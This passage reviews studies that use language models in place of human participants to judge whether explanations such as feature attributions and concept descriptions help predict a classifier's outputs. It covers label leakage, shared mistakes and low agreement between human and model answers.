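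$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)$$

Since $a$ cannot exceed 1, a score of 0.7 requires $b$ to be at least 0.4. The simulator must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without knowing anything about the classifier.

A language model can appear to simulate a classifier when the same texts mislead both. Suppose a dentist's biography mostly describes operations on the jaw. A classifier might label it "surgeon", and a language model trying to name the profession might do the same. The language model would get credit for simulating the classifier, although it had only made the same mistake. Balancing the examples by classifier correctness does not prevent this. The problem matters for human experiments too, since ambiguous texts can mislead people and classifiers in the same way.

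On long IMDb film reviews, the simulators were too accurate to reproduce the classifier's mistakes. They gave the true label more than 90% of the time when given only the class names, but they matched the classifier on only about half of the reviews, whatever the prompt contained.

Adding examples and explanations changed few answers. Across all the datasets and simulators, any two kinds of prompt led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of texts. Even poor explanations barely lowered scores. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method gave a concept described by words such as "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist", while another gave "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it. Qwen's average score was 0.712 with either method.

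Explicitly telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output, even when they would disagree with it, generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most on short comments labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators were less accurate without them. The researchers acknowledge that these results do not prove the simulators ignored the explanations.

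### Revealing the hidden labels

Hiding the class names stops the simulator from answering "surgeon" directly, but it creates another shortcut. To demonstrate this, the researchers invented an explanation that only names the predicted class. If the classifier puts a surgeon's biography in Class_0, the explanation is "surgeon". The simulator can then learn that Class_0 stands for surgeon and answer "Class_0" for the next surgeon's biography, without learning anything about how the classifier decides.

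When the names were hidden, this explanation raised the average score by 13.8 points over no explanation, 2.2 points more than the best real method did. When the names were visible, it made almost no difference (0.2 points). The best real method therefore raised the score by almost 12 points with hidden names, but much of that gain may have come from its concept words revealing the labels. Medical words describing a surgeon's concept, for example, would reveal the label almost as well as the name itself.

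The researchers tested only concept explanations with hidden names, but feature scores should have the same problem. If LIME highlights "surgery" in several texts labelled Class_0, the label's meaning is obvious. This occurs even when the test texts have no explanations, unlike the leakage that worried Hase and Bansal.

The main recommendation is to include an explanation that reveals only the labels, so that researchers can measure how much this shortcut helps. They should also use several simulators, preferably stronger models, report results for each one separately, and give effect sizes as well as significance. Other recommendations are to include extra classifier mistakes and to choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot easily solve from prior knowledge.

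These measures would help, but extra mistakes alone would not stop a simulator from gaining credit for errors it happens to share with the classifier. Reporting accuracy separately for the classifier's correct and incorrect outputs would also be useful. The simulators in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger models might better follow the instruction to simulate, or they might rely even more on solving the task themselves.

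### Feature scores turned into sentences

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, reports much larger gains from feature attributions in a counterfactual test. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. Three language models answered the questions, and GPT-5-mini, again in place of human participants, predicted each model's answer to the second question from its answer to the first.

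The researchers used a version of SHAP for generated text to find the word or sentence in the passage that had most influenced the first answer, then inserted it into a fixed phrase, such as "The model mainly relies on the sentence …". They compared these explanations with those the models wrote themselves. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each type of explanation increased the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

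| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Sentence and word, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's justification, written after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before its answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

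The sentences may have helped the simulator by supplying facts. The published prompts for the simulator contain the two questions and the first answer, but not the passage. One of the quoted sentences states that Arthur Woolf invented a method in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. A simulator that sees this sentence can answer several other questions about Woolf without understanding the model.

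Randomly chosen sentences helped less, adding 4.5 points for Llama. The researchers take the advantage over random sentences as evidence that the attribution scores contain useful information about the model. But it could also arise because people tend to write several questions about the same informative sentence, so the sentence that supports one answer often contains the answer to the next question.

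The models' own reasoning seems to have helped in much the same way, mostly by providing information about the passage and the questions rather than about the particular model. When GPT-5-mini was given one model's reasoning and had to predict another model's answers, it still achieved 79% to 98% of the gain it got from the second model's own reasoning.

A second test supports this interpretation. The researchers trained a smaller language model on the answers and explanations, then gave it new questions with the passage but no explanations. Training on the most influential sentences changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points, so the large gain disappeared. Access to the passage may not be the only reason, because the model also did not have the explanations when it answered the new questions.

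The results also depend on wording and on the simulator in ways that are hard to explain. Adding the most influential word to the sentence roughly halved the gain for Llama, even though it removed no information. With DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, the gain from the sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points.

### Do people and language models agree?

Hong and Roth gave a simulation test to both people and language models in January 2026. The explanations were GPT-4's accounts of its own answers, so the results are not evidence about feature scores, but they allow a comparison of human and model participants.

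Explanations raised people's accuracy by only two points. They raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 17 points and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's by about 30, averaged over the types of question and explanation. Part of this difference arose because the language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to guess. The models declined less often when given explanations. If they had flipped a coin whenever they declined, their average gains would have been about 9 and 15 points, still much larger than people's.

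The two groups also gave different answers to individual questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same prediction as people about 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. The breakdown by question type puts GPT-4.1, the stronger model, at about 57% in both cases. With only two possible answers, that is very little agreement. If people are right 63.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on

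$$0.634 \times 0.75 + 0.366 \times 0.25 \approx 0.57$$

or about 57% of the questions. The exact figure depends on GPT-4.1's accuracy on those particular questions, but the data give little sign that it made the same mistakes as people.

Low agreement between language models and people on individual answers would matter less if both led to the same ranking of explanation methods. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which conclusions from language models tended to match those from people, but they acknowledge having "no actual proof" that their own ranking would match a human one.

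### What simulators can tell us about people

Language models avoid some of the difficulties that people have in these experiments. Hase and Bansal's participants had to remember 16 explanations, while a language model acting as the simulator has all the examples and explanations in its prompt. It also receives scores as text, so the size of a coloured word cannot distract it as it did Schuff and colleagues' participants. Explanations may therefore help a simulator through information that people would forget or misread.

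An explanation can also help people without helping a language model. A language model that already knows how to classify film reviews may make little use of an explanation that would help a person unfamiliar with the task. It may also be sensitive to small changes in the prompt that people would hardly notice. If an explanation fails to help a language model, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would fail to help people.

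Thousands of predictions from a few language models do not replace a large group of people. Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 gave the same answer about 85% of the time in the September study. Adding test items makes the estimate for these models more precise but does not measure how much people differ from one another.

Simulators are more useful for checking an experiment before people take part. Researchers can use them to test cheaply whether an explanation reveals the labels, whether random highlights work as well, and whether the task can be solved without information about the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues also recommend checking explanations with their intended users where possible.

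A good way to test whether language models can replace human participants would be to repeat a human experiment with a clear result. In Colin and colleagues' study, the best saliency maps raised people's accuracy by 21 points in the task with wolves, but no map helped in the task with foxes. Researchers could give the same photographs, maps and prediction tasks to a language model that can process images. If the maps helped the model on both tasks or on neither, it would be a poor substitute for people, at least with saliency maps.
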